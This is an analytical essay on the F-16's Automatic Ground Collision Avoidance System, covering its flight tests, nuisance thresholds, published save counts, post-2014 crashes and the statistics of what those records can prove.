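The 1998 campaign is the easiest to follow in detail because an Aviation Week editor, a former flight test engineer, flew in the back seat for an hour and wrote about it in *Ground Collision Avoidance System*. In 29 flights, the team flew more than 350 test maneuvers, including dives at the ground and at mountainsides.

The team could do this safely because the pilot can set a minimum height above the terrain, which the software treats as the ground. Raising this floor gives a test pilot room for error without changing the problem the software has to solve. On the editor's flight, the test pilot, Prosser, imitated a pilot passing out in a hard turn. He set the floor at 6,000 feet, rolled into a 5 g turn at 20,250 feet, then relaxed and let the nose drop. Auto GCAS took over with the aircraft 55 degrees nose down at 530 knots, and the aircraft's lowest point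 in the recovery was 280 feet above the floor. The student over Arizona entered a similar dive 18 years later, at a higher speed and with no artificial floor.

Prosser also re-flew a fatal accident in which a pilot wearing night-vision goggles lost the horizon and let the nose fall, this time with a floor of 500 feet. He attempted another, in which a pilot looked back over his shoulder to watch his bomb hit, but the engineers on the ground called off the run when his dive steepened to 28 degrees instead of the planned 20. They watched speed, dive angle and bank angle from a mobile control room and could abort any run that left its limits. For a steep dive, the limits were 10 degrees of dive, 20 degrees of bank and 50 knots. The pilot could also start a recovery himself by squeezing the gun trigger.

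*Testing of an Automatic, Low Altitude, All Terrain Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Fergione, Weigelt and colleagues, 1998) describes the aircraft modifications, control room and safety reviews behind the flights as lengthy and complex. Each additional run, however, took little extra effort. Because the terrain did not change between runs, the engineers could look for the cause of any unexpected result in the aircraft, its software or its data.

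The team first let the pilot override the recovery with the stick at any time. They were surprised to find that during hard pull-ups, an override lasting only 0.3 seconds made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet more altitude and descend through the floor. They therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during a recovery but let him pull harder. He could still cancel the recovery with a switch on the stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

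The flights also had to show that Auto GCAS would not intervene unnecessarily. With the floor at 50 feet, Prosser flew a low-level course about 200 feet above the desert at 520 to 560 knots, crossing power lines and rolling upside down to follow the far sides of ridges. The system made no unwanted recoveries.

Tests with a raised floor don't fully show the effects of errors in the map or in the aircraft's measured height, because those errors matter most in the last few feet above the ground. None of the program's pilots would set the floor below 100 feet when diving at the side of the mountain.

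### Where the 1.5 seconds came from

Engineers first had to decide how early Auto GCAS could act without being a nuisance. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) note in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* that only one criterion then existed for telling valid warnings from nuisances. This was presumably the 1.5-second threshold from the 1995 study, in which pilots flew at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to.

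Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain why the pilots rated their anxiety after each run. A pilot who means to wait until his own limit may still pull up too soon or too late, and his rating helps to identify those runs. The engineers then calculated the time available when the pilots pulled up, and chose the threshold from these values.

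Aviation Week's editor describes the result a little differently, writing that pilots pulled up about 1.5 seconds before they would have hit the ground. That cannot be right for a steep dive, because an aircraft descending at 200 m/s would then be 300 meters up, and a 5 g pull-up needs 500 meters by the stopping formula for a wall. The 1.5 seconds are in addition to the time the recovery takes.

Engineers call this interval the nuisance budget, because every source of error has to fit inside it. The budget equals 300 meters of height at a descent rate of 200 m/s, but only 30 meters at 20 m/s. A 30-meter buffer for map errors would therefore take up a tenth of the budget at the faster rate and all of it at the slower one. This helps explain why nuisance is hardest to avoid in low-level flight, and why pilots can choose smaller buffers there.

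Earlier attempts to define nuisance had used height above the ground. Lyons and colleagues write that the time criterion stays the same for all aircraft, because the recovery calculation already accounts for what each aircraft can do. The criterion may still vary between pilots. On one run at the mountain, Prosser's own limit came about 2 seconds later than the editor's, a larger gap than the whole budget. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) reports that the 2007–2010 program used a pilot-activated recovery to develop its nuisance criteria. Because the autopilot flies that recovery, differences in how hard each pilot pulls no longer affect the measurement.

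A margin of 1.5 seconds is small by Air Force flight-test standards. LeClair and colleagues report that testers treat a dive as routine if it leaves more than 8 seconds and as high risk if it leaves less than 2.5. Below 1.5 seconds, testers require a well-tested and trusted automatic recovery system. LeClair and colleagues caution that nobody has statistically validated the crash probabilities attached to these bands. They consider a recovery with 4 to 10 seconds left acceptable for a disoriented private pilot.

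### The 98 percent figure

Controlled flight into terrain accounts for 75 percent of F-16 fatalities, and Auto GCAS "can prevent 98 percent of these", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The laboratory gives no basis for the second number. Lyons and colleagues make a weaker claim, that the designers meant the system to prevent up to 98 percent of historical incidents. They add that test pilots experienced this high reliability in flight, but give no count of successes and failures.

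The 98 percent figure therefore looks like a design target set against accident records that later became a claim about performance. It may well be accurate, but without the number of accidents and an explanation of how engineers judged each one, it has the same weakness that Mapes found in the study he was given.

Griffin and colleagues make a separate, stronger claim that flight tests showed the digital system was effective against all historical F-16 ground collisions with the landing gear up. They do not describe how the tests showed this. Test pilots can copy the speed, bank and dive angle of an old accident above a raised floor, as Prosser did, but Fabara counts 34 such accidents between 1992 and 2004 alone, and re-flying every one over its own terrain would have been a huge undertaking. Most likely the pilots flew representative cases and the engineers extended the results to the others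 by simulation or analysis.

The two claims are compatible if the missing 2 percent happened with the landing gear down, when Auto GCAS is on standby. Several F-16 operators had asked for protection during landing too. Engineers studied the idea and concluded that a recovery maneuver would be hard to integrate and likely to be a nuisance. Griffin and colleagues recommend automating parts of the landing instead.

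Even a perfect score on past accidents is limited statistical evidence. If 34 accidents were a random sample and Auto GCAS would have prevented all of them, the true prevention rate could be as low as 92 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Establishing a rate of at least 98 percent would take about 149 successes without a failure. The 2,000 recoveries of 2010 far exceed that number, but engineers chose the conditions, so the flights are not a random sample of future accidents. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots who trust Auto GCAS too much might fly more aggressively. Past accidents would then be a poorer guide to future ones.

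The protection rate of a related civilian system, measured in simulation, is better documented than the F-16's. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) reports that NASA software tuned for small private aircraft prevented 98.5 percent of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated situations. The similarity to the F-16's figure is a coincidence. When run on recorded data from more than 8,000 real flights, the software triggered unneeded recoveries in over 30 percent of them, mostly around airports. A protection rate means little without the nuisance rate, because a system that intervened constantly could also prevent most collisions.

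Harmful mistakes are even rarer and harder to measure. LeClair and colleagues propose that a civilian Auto GCAS should cause a dangerous false recovery in cruise less than once per 100,000 flight hours. Showing this through flight tests alone would take about 300,000 hours without such a failure, and their own campaign with the NASA software lasted 61.3 hours. They conclude that engineers also need to run many randomized simulations. Simulation is credible here because terrain maps exist and engineers can check their aircraft model against flight tests.

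### Several ways out

An aircraft that climbs less well than a fighter may be unable to clear a ridge that it could easily turn away from. If the system could only command a climb, it would have to act far from the ridge, and a pilot planning to turn would consider that a nuisance.

NASA compared the two approaches on a small drone, using software that ran on a phone. According to Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA Successfully Test Auto GCAS on Small UAVs* (2012), the version with several escape paths noticeably reduced nuisance activations. LeClair and colleagues came to a similar view from their flights with a small civilian aircraft. They had expected to need hard pull-ups, as on fighters, to keep nuisance activations low, but much gentler maneuvers may be enough when several paths are available. This matters because certified civilian autopilots generally command less than 2 g.

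In *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, Trombetta (2016) developed an automatic ground collision avoidance system for large aircraft at the Air Force Institute of Technology. The system predicts three or five escape paths from the aircraft's present state. It does nothing while at least one path is clear. Once all of them are predicted to hit terrain, it flies the one with the longest time until collision.

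Suppose an aircraft approaches a ridge and the software predicts that a straight climb would hit it after 14 seconds and a left turn after 20, but a right turn would miss it. The pilot keeps control because one path is still clear. A few seconds later, the software predicts that the right turn would also hit terrain, but only after 25 seconds. The system then turns right because that path has the longest time before impact. Taken literally, this rule would put the aircraft on a path that ends in the ground. Trombetta therefore includes a time safety margin, so that the system acts while the path can still be flown safely.

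Each escape path has a safe set, which contains the states from which the path is known to work. The system may wait as long as the aircraft is in at least one of these sets. Adding a path can enlarge their union but never shrink it. The best possible system would calculate the ideal escape each time, but Trombetta notes that these calculations were too slow to use in flight, so he used them afterwards as a benchmark.

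His team flew the three-path and five-path versions on a Learjet against digital terrain, with no real mountain ahead. He concluded that three paths are enough if all three include a climb, and recommended that the system keep checking the terrain during the escape. The F-16's pull-up normally takes it above the terrain within seconds, but a turn takes an aircraft over ground that was not previously ahead of it, and a slower aircraft takes longer to get clear. Gahan (2019), in *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft*, developed the approach further and flight-tested it under the name Have MEDUSA.

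All these designs give up the advantage of relying on a single maneuver but keep the other three advantages of terrain. A ridge that blocks a left turn does not move to block a right turn, so the last open path stays open for as long as predicted.

### Avoiding another aircraft

Auto ACAS has no map of the hazard because it is another fighter. Griffin and colleagues attribute about a quarter of US F-16 operational accidents to mid-air collisions. Engineers redesigned the system around 2012 for mock dogfights, where these collisions are most likely and pilots deliberately fly close to each other.

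Climbing does not always avoid a collision with another aircraft as it does with terrain, since the other aircraft may be above or may also climb, so Auto ACAS considers nine maneuvers. The maneuvers chosen for the aircraft must also be compatible. With nine candidates each, two aircraft have 81 possible pairs of maneuvers, and three aircraft have 729 combinations.

Each aircraft sends the other its position, speed and altitude over a radio data link. Amy Burns, who managed the program at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that this lets aircraft "cooperatively de-conflict or smartly avoid each other". Auto ACAS therefore relies on the other aircraft to carry compatible equipment, transmit truthful data and help avoid the collision.

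The link also has to be fast. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a wingman who must stay at least 30 meters from his leader. If the leader begins a 5 g turn and the wingman's computer receives no update, the leader will be 30 meters from his predicted position after 1.1 seconds. After a tenth of a second, the error would be only about 25 centimeters. Frequent updates give the computer some of the information about a moving aircraft that the terrain map gives it about the ground, but they depend on a transmitter on the other aircraft.

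The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS) combines Auto GCAS and Auto ACAS. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that flight tests in 2017 showed it to be suitable for operational use. Testing against another aircraft takes more coordination than testing against a mountain. A test team can enlarge the required separation, much as Prosser raised the floor, but to repeat a run it has to bring two aircraft back to the same relative position, speed and attitude. Prosser found it difficult to put even one aircraft into a steep dive within the limits.

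The obstacle to fielding Auto ICAS was the data link, because the one used in the tests was unsuitable for squadrons. Burns said the system still needed an operational link with a high data rate and encryption. The laboratory was developing a version for the F-35 with the United Kingdom and planned to fly it in the summer of 2022, but expected the same obstacle. In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, Weber (2024) wrote for the laboratory that the team had developed both Auto ACAS and Auto ICAS, but did not mention any squadron that used them. It is unclear whether either has entered service since.

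Auto GCAS reached the F-35 in 2019. It needs no cooperation from anyone outside the aircraft, which made it much easier to introduce one aircraft at a time. A fighter with Auto ACAS, however, gains little until the aircraft around it have compatible equipment too.

### When two recoveries conflict

Two monitors can command opposite maneuvers even when both are working correctly. If a fighter were descending toward a hillside with a wingman just above it, Auto GCAS would pull up into the wingman, while a system designed only to avoid the wingman might push down toward the hill.

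LeClair and colleagues use a risk ratio, borrowed from airliner collision avoidance, that takes such cases into account:

risk ratio = (collisions beyond the system's reach + failed recoveries + collisions the system causes) / collisions without the system.

Suppose there would have been 100 collisions without the system, and with it there are 2 of the first kind, 3 failed recoveries and 1 collision caused by a recovery. The ratio is then 0.06. A ratio above 1 means the system causes more collisions than it prevents. Pulling up into a wingman would count as a collision caused by a recovery, and tests with no other aircraft nearby would never reveal it. LeClair and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a reminder that preventing some accidents is not enough if the system causes others. The 737 MAX crashes involved an automatic system that pushed the nose down when it should not have.

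NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), the framework behind the civilian software that Hook and colleagues tested, uses runtime assurance with separate modules. When such a framework has several monitors, a decision module must rank their requests so that only one recovery reaches the autopilot. Ranking by severity works well when some hazards are much worse than others. For example, an aircraft should leave its permitted airspace rather than hit a hill, because it can survive leaving the airspace.

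Hitting either the hill or the wingman could be fatal, so severity does not determine which to avoid first. Always giving the ground priority makes some sense because the wingman may move and the hill will not, but this rule would pull the aircraft into the wingman if he stayed where he was, even when a climbing turn would have missed both. The system can avoid this mistake by checking every candidate maneuver against both hazards before choosing one. The candidates must then include one that clears both, and the system may have to act earlier, while such a maneuver is still possible.

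### A moving hazard that cooperates

The straight-line model from the theory of pursuit shows how much Auto ACAS gains from a cooperative partner. Replacing the wall in v² ≤ 2ad with another vehicle that also brakes, at up to b, adds the two decelerations together:

v² ≤ 2(a + b)d.

With a and b both 40 m/s² and a distance of 1,000 meters, the vehicles can safely close at up to 400 m/s, compared with 283 m/s for the wall. If the second vehicle's equipment fails and it continues at constant speed, the limit is 283 m/s again. If it accelerates toward the first one as hard as it can, no closing speed is safe. The second vehicle moves in all three cases, but the safe closing speed depends on whether it cooperates, fails to respond or attacks.

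These numbers are only illustrative, because real fighters turn away instead of braking. The flight tests of Auto ACAS and Auto ICAS are still evidence about how the systems work when both aircraft cooperate. A mock opponent turns hard and unpredictably to get behind the other aircraft, but he does not want to hit it, and his own system will turn him away if he gets too close. An enemy pilot would not join the data link, and a missile steers toward the collision that Auto ACAS is meant to prevent.

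## What the record of saves shows

Flight tests include only the dives that engineers think of and pilots are willing to fly. Since 2014, Auto GCAS has also operated in unplanned emergencies, and Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, credits it with saving 12 F-16s. That is good evidence that the system prevents collisions with the ground, but 12 is a small number, and a count of saves leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent. To judge how reliable Auto GCAS is, we need to know how many crashes to expect without it and how many happened despite it.

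### The published counts

*F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) announced in September that the Air Force would begin fielding Auto GCAS that fall. Program manager Amy Burns told Air & Space Forces Magazine that two saves followed within four months. Airman Magazine counted three saves by early 2016 and a fourth, of the student over Arizona, that May.

In May 2020, a Lockheed Martin tweet reproduced by Defence Blog put the total saved at 10 pilots and 9 F-16s. Another save that July raised it to 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, the figures in both Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. One aircraft was presumably a two-seater, which would explain the extra pilot. A year later, according to Popular Science's *How software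 saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, Lockheed Martin still counted 11 pilots saved in F-16s, plus one in an F-22.

The newest figure comes from Tal Galaor, who runs Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm. He told a defense conference that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

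| Date of the count | Aircraft | Pilots | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four months of service | 2 | 2 | Program manager, in Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Early 2016 | 3 | 3 | Airman Magazine (official) |
| May 2016 | 4 | 4 | Airman Magazine (official) |
| 14 May 2020 | 9 | 10 | Lockheed Martin, in Defence Blog |
| 2021 | 10 | 11 | Lockheed Martin, in Popular Science |
| Undated, between July 2020 and summer 2022 | 10 | 11 | Air Force Research Laboratory (official) |
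| 2022 | not given | 11 in F-16s, 1 in an F-22 | Lockheed Martin, in Popular Science |
| Undated | 11 | 12 | Air Force Research Laboratory (official) |
| Undated | 12 | 13 | Lockheed Martin (promotional) |
| 2 December 2026 | 12 | at least 13 | Lockheed Martin, in NEWSru.co.il |

The laboratory's total of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved appears to be the highest the Air Force has published. The laboratory does not name the aircraft types, so the 11 may not all be F-16s. They could be ten F-16s and the F-22.

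Galaor's figures probably come from Lockheed Martin's product page, which gives the same ones. The page has no date, and its text still refers to June 2019 as a future date. Since the company counted only nine aircraft in May 2020, someone must have updated the number without revising the text. The figure repeated in December 2026 could therefore be several years old.

The timing of the saves also suggests that the published count has fallen behind the actual number. Ten F-16 saves happened in less than six years, up to July 2020, but the published total has risen by only two in the more than six years since. If saves had arrived at a steady rate, the chance that at least ten of the twelve would fall in the first period is about 1 in 80. Pilots may have become more careful, or the F-16s may have flown less, but an outdated count is more likely.

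### Who decides what counts as a save

The Air Force Safety Center, which keeps the service's accident records, counts a save if the aircraft would have crashed without the system. It applied this test to two incidents in 2020 in which F-16 pilots lost consciousness over the Nevada Test and Training Range. In January, one pilot passed out at 15,800 feet, and Auto GCAS took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground. In July, another passed out at 17,000 feet, and the system took over at about 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with it, as the student over Arizona had done, but the Safety Center told Popular Science that "their actions alone would not have been in time" to avoid hitting the ground.

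Investigators cannot rerun the flight with the system switched off, so they have to infer what would have happened from the F-16's head-up display recording, its flight data and interviews with the pilot. They can also consider how late the system acts. Burns told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it acts with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of time available, whereas alert pilots in the 1990s tests had pulled up by about 1.5 seconds. A pilot who still has not pulled up when the system acts is therefore probably in trouble. Some pilots may still have been about to pull up, in which case the system would be credited with preventing a crash that would not have happened.

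The inference is harder to draw for the F-22, whose version of Auto GCAS does not scan the terrain. The pilot sets a minimum altitude, and the system treats it as an artificial floor. According to Popular Science, the Safety Center counts three F-22 saves, while Lockheed Martin counts one.

Both sources agree on an event over Alaska in June 2020. The pilot was concentrating on a display and let the aircraft roll to 135 degrees of bank, partly upside down, while the nose dropped. The system took over at 13,520 feet above sea level and about 600 miles per hour, and the aircraft came within about 2,600 feet of the ground.

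In December 2016, however, an F-22 pilot over the Gulf of Mexico recovered without an automatic maneuver. The aircraft was descending at 9,400 feet per minute when an alert sounded at 1,540 feet, and the pilot leveled off at 1,430. The Safety Center counted this as a save because the pilot was disoriented and, without the alert, would probably have gone below the 1,000-foot floor or hit the water. This test is looser than the one for the Nevada pilots, because an aircraft can go below an artificial floor without crashing. It also credits the system for a warning that a conscious pilot responded to in time.

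The third event, in March 2021, looks much more like an F-16 save. A pilot practicing close combat over the Pacific lost sight of the other aircraft and, while searching for it, let his own aircraft dive toward the sea. The system took control at 4,520 feet with the nose 42 degrees down and the speed around 800 miles per hour, and the aircraft bottomed out at 1,730 feet. Lockheed Martin left the event out of its count on the advice of a Department of Defense safety office, which had reviewed all three events and accepted only the one over Alaska. The company also said it had too little data from the F-22's software to do its usual analysis. Reasonable people with access to the reports could therefore credit the F-22's system with one save or three.

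The number of pilots saved is less certain than the number of aircraft saved, because a pilot can survive a crash by ejecting. Fabara reports that 34 US Air Force F-16s flew into terrain between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. At that rate, 12 crashes would have killed eight or nine people. The rate is too low for unconscious pilots, who could not have ejected and who account for at least three of the saves. Even so, some of the 13 pilots counted as saved might have lived without Auto GCAS.

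### The save over Syria

At least one save probably took place on a combat sortie. The first pilot the system saved, in November 2014, was diving to fire at a ground target. Norris's *Ground Collision Avoidance System ‘Saves’ First F-16 In Syria* says the F-16 was "believed to be taking part in combat operations" against Islamic State. SteveC's forum post, *Ground Collision Avoidance System ‘Saves’ First F-16*, quotes slightly more of Norris's article, which dates the attack to 10 November and says the aircraft flew from Jordan. The article describes these details as unconfirmed, although the Air Force acknowledged the save.

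The pilot also pulled up, at 7 g instead of the system's 5 g. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the recovery at just over 500 feet in one place and 1,680 feet in another. It says the pilot's help saved about 1,300 feet of altitude, without which the second figure would drop to about 380 feet. These heights cannot all refer to the same point in the same recovery, but all are very low for a fighter in a steep dive.

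This save shows that Auto GCAS can be useful in war. An opponent on the ground gives a pilot a reason to dive, and the pilot may stare at the target for too long. But the hazard that the system avoided was the desert terrain, which matched its map. The published accounts give no indication that the people under attack had deceived the system or forced the dive, or that the recovery had to avoid their fire.

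Most of the other known saves came in training. The second save involved a pilot deployed from Germany with the 480th Fighter Squadron, but he was on a training sortie over the Mediterranean. The Arizona student was practicing air combat, and the two pilots saved in 2020 were over a training range. Practice opponents contributed to some of these dives. In the F-22 event over the Pacific, the pilot was paying attention to another aircraft, while the danger was the sea below. Auto GCAS avoided the sea without needing to know where the other aircraft was.

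### How many crashes to expect

The 34 crashes of 1992–2004 come to 2.6 a year. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force lost 87 F-16s and 69 lives in such crashes from 1979 until it began fitting Auto GCAS, a similar rate of about 2.5 aircraft a year. According to Burns, the six warning systems that engineers had added by then did not change the accident rate per flight hour.

To compare those years with the period since 2014, we need to know how much the equipped aircraft have flown. By 2016 more than 600 newer F-16s (Block 40 and later) had the system, according to Airman Magazine. More than 300 older aircraft, whose analog flight controls needed extra hardware, had yet to receive it in 2021. According to the Safety Center, about two-thirds of the fleet had the system in 2022.

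If the whole fleet still flies as much as it used to, a first estimate is two-thirds of 2.6, or about 1.7 crashes a year. That gives ten expected crashes in equipped aircraft by July 2020 and about 21 by December 2026.

This is almost certainly too high, because the Air Force had many more F-16s in the 1990s and flew them more in total. The published counts of saves come without flying hours, so a better estimate needs assumptions. Suppose the fleet averaged 375,000 hours a year in 1992–2004 and each equipped aircraft now flies 200 hours a year. These are rough figures of about the right size. The old crash rate would then be

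34 / (13 × 375,000) = 0.7 per 100,000 hours.

If 600 equipped aircraft each fly 200 hours a year, the fleet flies 120,000 hours annually. At the old rate, it would have 0.84 crashes a year, or about five by July 2020 and ten by December 2026. Both totals are slightly too high because the Air Force needed time to equip the aircraft.

Ten saves by July 2020 match the first estimate and are double the second. If the second estimate is correct, the chance of ten or more real emergencies by then was only about 3 percent. Perhaps the equipped aircraft flew more than 200 hours a year, or some of them would have avoided a crash without the system. Pilots who trusted the system may also have taken more risks, as Lyons and colleagues feared. The number of saves is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

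The Air Force's own forecast, which Fabara gives as 14 aircraft and 10 people saved over the remaining life of the F-16, was lower than either estimate. Its ratio of people to aircraft is nearly the same as in the crashes of 1992–2004, so the forecasters probably scaled down that accident record. The number of aircraft saved has almost reached the forecast. The number of pilots saved passed it years ago, partly because that number includes every pilot, as if all of them would otherwise have died.

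### Ground crashes since 2014

A crash counts against Auto GCAS only if the aircraft had the system, the system was on, and it was designed to handle that kind of emergency. Several fatal crashes since 2014 fail at least one of these conditions.

Two F-16 pilots died within a month of each other just as the Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS. Matthew LaCourse, a contract pilot and retired officer, became disoriented on an intercept mission and crashed into the Gulf of Mexico on 6 November 2014. On 1 December, Captain William Dubois hit the ground while approaching to land at a base in the Middle East. The pilot saved over the Mediterranean had known both men, and he wrote to the laboratory that the system might have prevented both crashes if the Air Force had introduced it earlier.

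He is probably right about LaCourse. Whether he is right about Dubois depends on how far the approach had progressed, because the system goes on standby when the landing gear is down. If the gear was already down, an F-16 with a working Auto GCAS would have crashed in the same way.

The Thunderbirds crash of 4 April 2018 is the most important case because the emergency was so similar to the ones that produced saves. The pilot, a member of the Air Force's display team, was practicing near Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, he flew upside down for about 22 seconds at 5,500 to 5,700 feet above the ground and then pulled down into a half-loop. Five seconds later he had reached 8.56 g and lost consciousness. Flying upside down had pushed blood toward his head, which lowered his tolerance for the hard pull. He began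 to move the controls again about one second before the aircraft hit the ground, 57 degrees nose down.

A 5 g recovery would probably have had enough height. The aircraft fell about 5,600 feet in ten or eleven seconds, an average of roughly 160 m/s. It fell faster in the second half than in the first, so it must have been at least 800 meters up when the pilot lost consciousness, some five seconds before impact. A descent at 200 m/s needs 500 meters by the stopping formula for a wall, plus some height for the roll.

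The Air Force was equipping the Thunderbirds' version of the F-16 with Auto GCAS, but the board's summary does not mention the system. The crash was a failure of Auto GCAS if it was fitted and switched on, but an argument for wider use if the team flew without it. The second seems more likely, because a display team has an obvious reason to avoid a system that may take over close to the ground, but this is a guess.

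The F-16 that crashed in Michigan in December 2020 belonged to the Wisconsin Air National Guard. The pilot was flying at night in bad weather and trying to deal with a satellite navigation problem. Air Force investigators attributed his death to spatial disorientation, a classic cause of controlled flight into terrain. His unit flew the Block 30, an older version of the F-16 that did not yet have Auto GCAS. Lockheed Martin had expected the Air Force to begin installing the system on Block 30 aircraft in 2020, but in 2021 the Safety Center was projecting early 2022. Auto GCAS might not have saved him anyway, because it needs to know where the aircraft is and blocks its own recovery when its navigation data fail a check.

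The closest case for the F-35 is the loss of a Japanese F-35A, which dived into the Pacific at night in April 2019. Japan's defense ministry concluded that the pilot had probably become disoriented. The F-35 did not yet have Auto GCAS, which Lockheed Martin planned to introduce that June. The program office has estimated that the system will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the F-35 fleet, but Lockheed Martin's 2022 tally included no F-35 saves.

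| Crash | What happened | Auto GCAS | Counts against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16, Gulf of Mexico, November 2014 | disoriented pilot hit the sea | probably not yet fitted | no |
| F-16, Middle East, December 2014 | hit the ground on a landing approach | probably not yet fitted; inactive with the gear down | no |
| F-16, Nevada, April 2018 | pilot lost consciousness in a display maneuver | unclear | only if fitted and on |
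| F-35A, Pacific, April 2019 | pilot probably disoriented | not yet fitted | no |
| F-16, Michigan, December 2020 | pilot disoriented at night | not fitted to this version | no |

Other F-16s have crashed for reasons unrelated to the system. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes an April 2018 crash at Lake Havasu City, Arizona, in which a jet ran off the end of the runway during an emergency landing and the pilot ejected safely. In September 2026 another F-16 crashed in Michigan after its pilot ejected. *F-16 Crashes in Northern Michigan, Pilot in Stable Condition After Ejecting* (Greet, 2026) reports radio traffic suggesting that the jet had hit a bird. An aircraft that has lost its engine cannot climb away from the ground for long, whatever software it carries. Mid-air collisions should also be counted separately, because Auto ACAS is the system designed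 to prevent them.

### What twelve successes can prove

Engineers call an occasion on which a safety system is needed a demand. If Auto GCAS fails on each demand with probability p, and demands are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A system that failed 22 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all twelve demands. The record therefore rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 22 percent. A system that failed one time in ten would still have a 28 percent chance of the same record. Showing a success rate of at least 98 percent at the same confidence would take 149 straight successes, or 149 years at one demand a year.

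A single failure makes a large difference in a sample this small. If the Thunderbirds crash counted as a true demand, the record would be 12 successes in 13 demands, and the failure rate could be as high as 32 percent.

The numbers from flight tests are much larger. Airman Magazine reports 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. Fabara's total of more than 2,000 for the same program may include recoveries pilots started themselves.

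| Record | Failure rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 saves, 1 failure | above 32% |
| 12 saves, no failures | above 22% |
| 149 successes, no failures | above 2% |
| 1,670 test recoveries, no failures | above 0.18% |

The last row does not apply to real emergencies, because the test dives were not a random sample of them. The saves come from real emergencies, but there are too few to establish a low failure rate on their own. The two records are more convincing together because the saves, like the one over Arizona, closely resemble the tests. No statistical formula captures this resemblance well, but it is a good reason to believe the failure rate is far below 22 percent.

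The calculation also assumes that there were exactly twelve demands on the system, which a list of saves cannot establish. The list includes only the crashes that Auto GCAS prevented. Its failures go into accident reports, and an event that occurred while the system was off may not be recorded in either place as a demand.

The record also omits false activations, although the system's requirements rank avoiding them above preventing collisions. At 120,000 hours a year, the equipped F-16s would have flown roughly 1.5 million hours by the end of 2026. If no recovery had endangered an aircraft, the rate of such events would be below one per 490,000 hours at 95 percent confidence. That is well below the limit of one per 100,000 hours in cruise that LeClair and colleagues propose for civilian aircraft. The Air Force has the flying hours and presumably the incident reports needed to calculate the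 actual rate, but no such figure seems to be public.

### Evidence from the crash rate

Counting a save requires a judgment about what would otherwise have happened. Counting crashes in equipped aircraft doesn't, so it is a useful check on the number of saves. If none of the saves had really prevented a crash, crashes should have continued at the old rate.

Suppose the old rate predicts ten crashes. Accidents of this kind are rare and mostly unrelated, so a Poisson distribution describes their number reasonably well. The chance of seeing none would be

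e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

The chance of seeing at most one would be about 1 in 2,000, so even someone who rejected every claimed save could conclude that something had made flying much safer.

The same method gives an upper limit on the remaining risk. If ten crashes were expected and none occurred, the crash rate would have fallen by at least 70 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With one crash, that figure would be 53 percent. If 21 crashes were expected, the figures would be about 86 and 77 percent. All of these are below 98 percent, but they are much stronger than anything twelve successes can establish, because they are based on every flight on which an equipped F-16 did not hit the ground.

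The Air Force has not published the comparison in this form. The closest statement is from Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at the Air Force Research Laboratory, who said Auto GCAS has "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the Block 40 and 50 aircraft. Price helped promote the system, but he would have had trouble making that claim if those aircraft were still crashing into the ground two or three times a year.

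A fall in the crash rate could have causes other than Auto GCAS. Training on disorientation may have improved, and squadrons may fly fewer low-level missions than they did in the 1990s. The total number of crashes would also fall because there are fewer F-16s. Measuring crashes per flying hour corrects for the size of the fleet, but it counts an hour of cruising the same as an hour of dive attacks. One cause of crashes, pilots losing consciousness, can also vary from year to year. Safety Center figures obtained by Popular Science show 12 cases across several types of aircraft in fiscal year 2019 and eight the year after, only two of which triggered Auto GCAS.

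Comparison with the older F-16s, which the same service flew without the system until 2022, can help separate these causes. Better training should have reduced crashes in both groups, while Auto GCAS could help only the equipped aircraft. The 2020 death in Michigan, in an unequipped aircraft, fits this pattern. The comparison is far from perfect, because the older aircraft belonged mostly to the Air National Guard and the Reserve, whose pilots tend to have more experience. Also, at the old rate, a group of some 300 aircraft would have had only about three crashes before 2022, too few for a precise result.

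### When past demands predict future ones

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that failure-free operation alone is weak evidence of future reliability. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, the odds that it will run for the same number again without failing are only about even.

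A similar result holds for demands. Suppose we considered every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely before the first save. After 12 successes, the next recovery has a 93 percent (13/14) chance of working, and the next 12 have a 52 percent (13/25) chance of all working. Most people who know Auto GCAS are more confident than that, so they must be relying on more than the count of saves. They also have the flight tests, the simple design and the well-understood physics of a pull-up.

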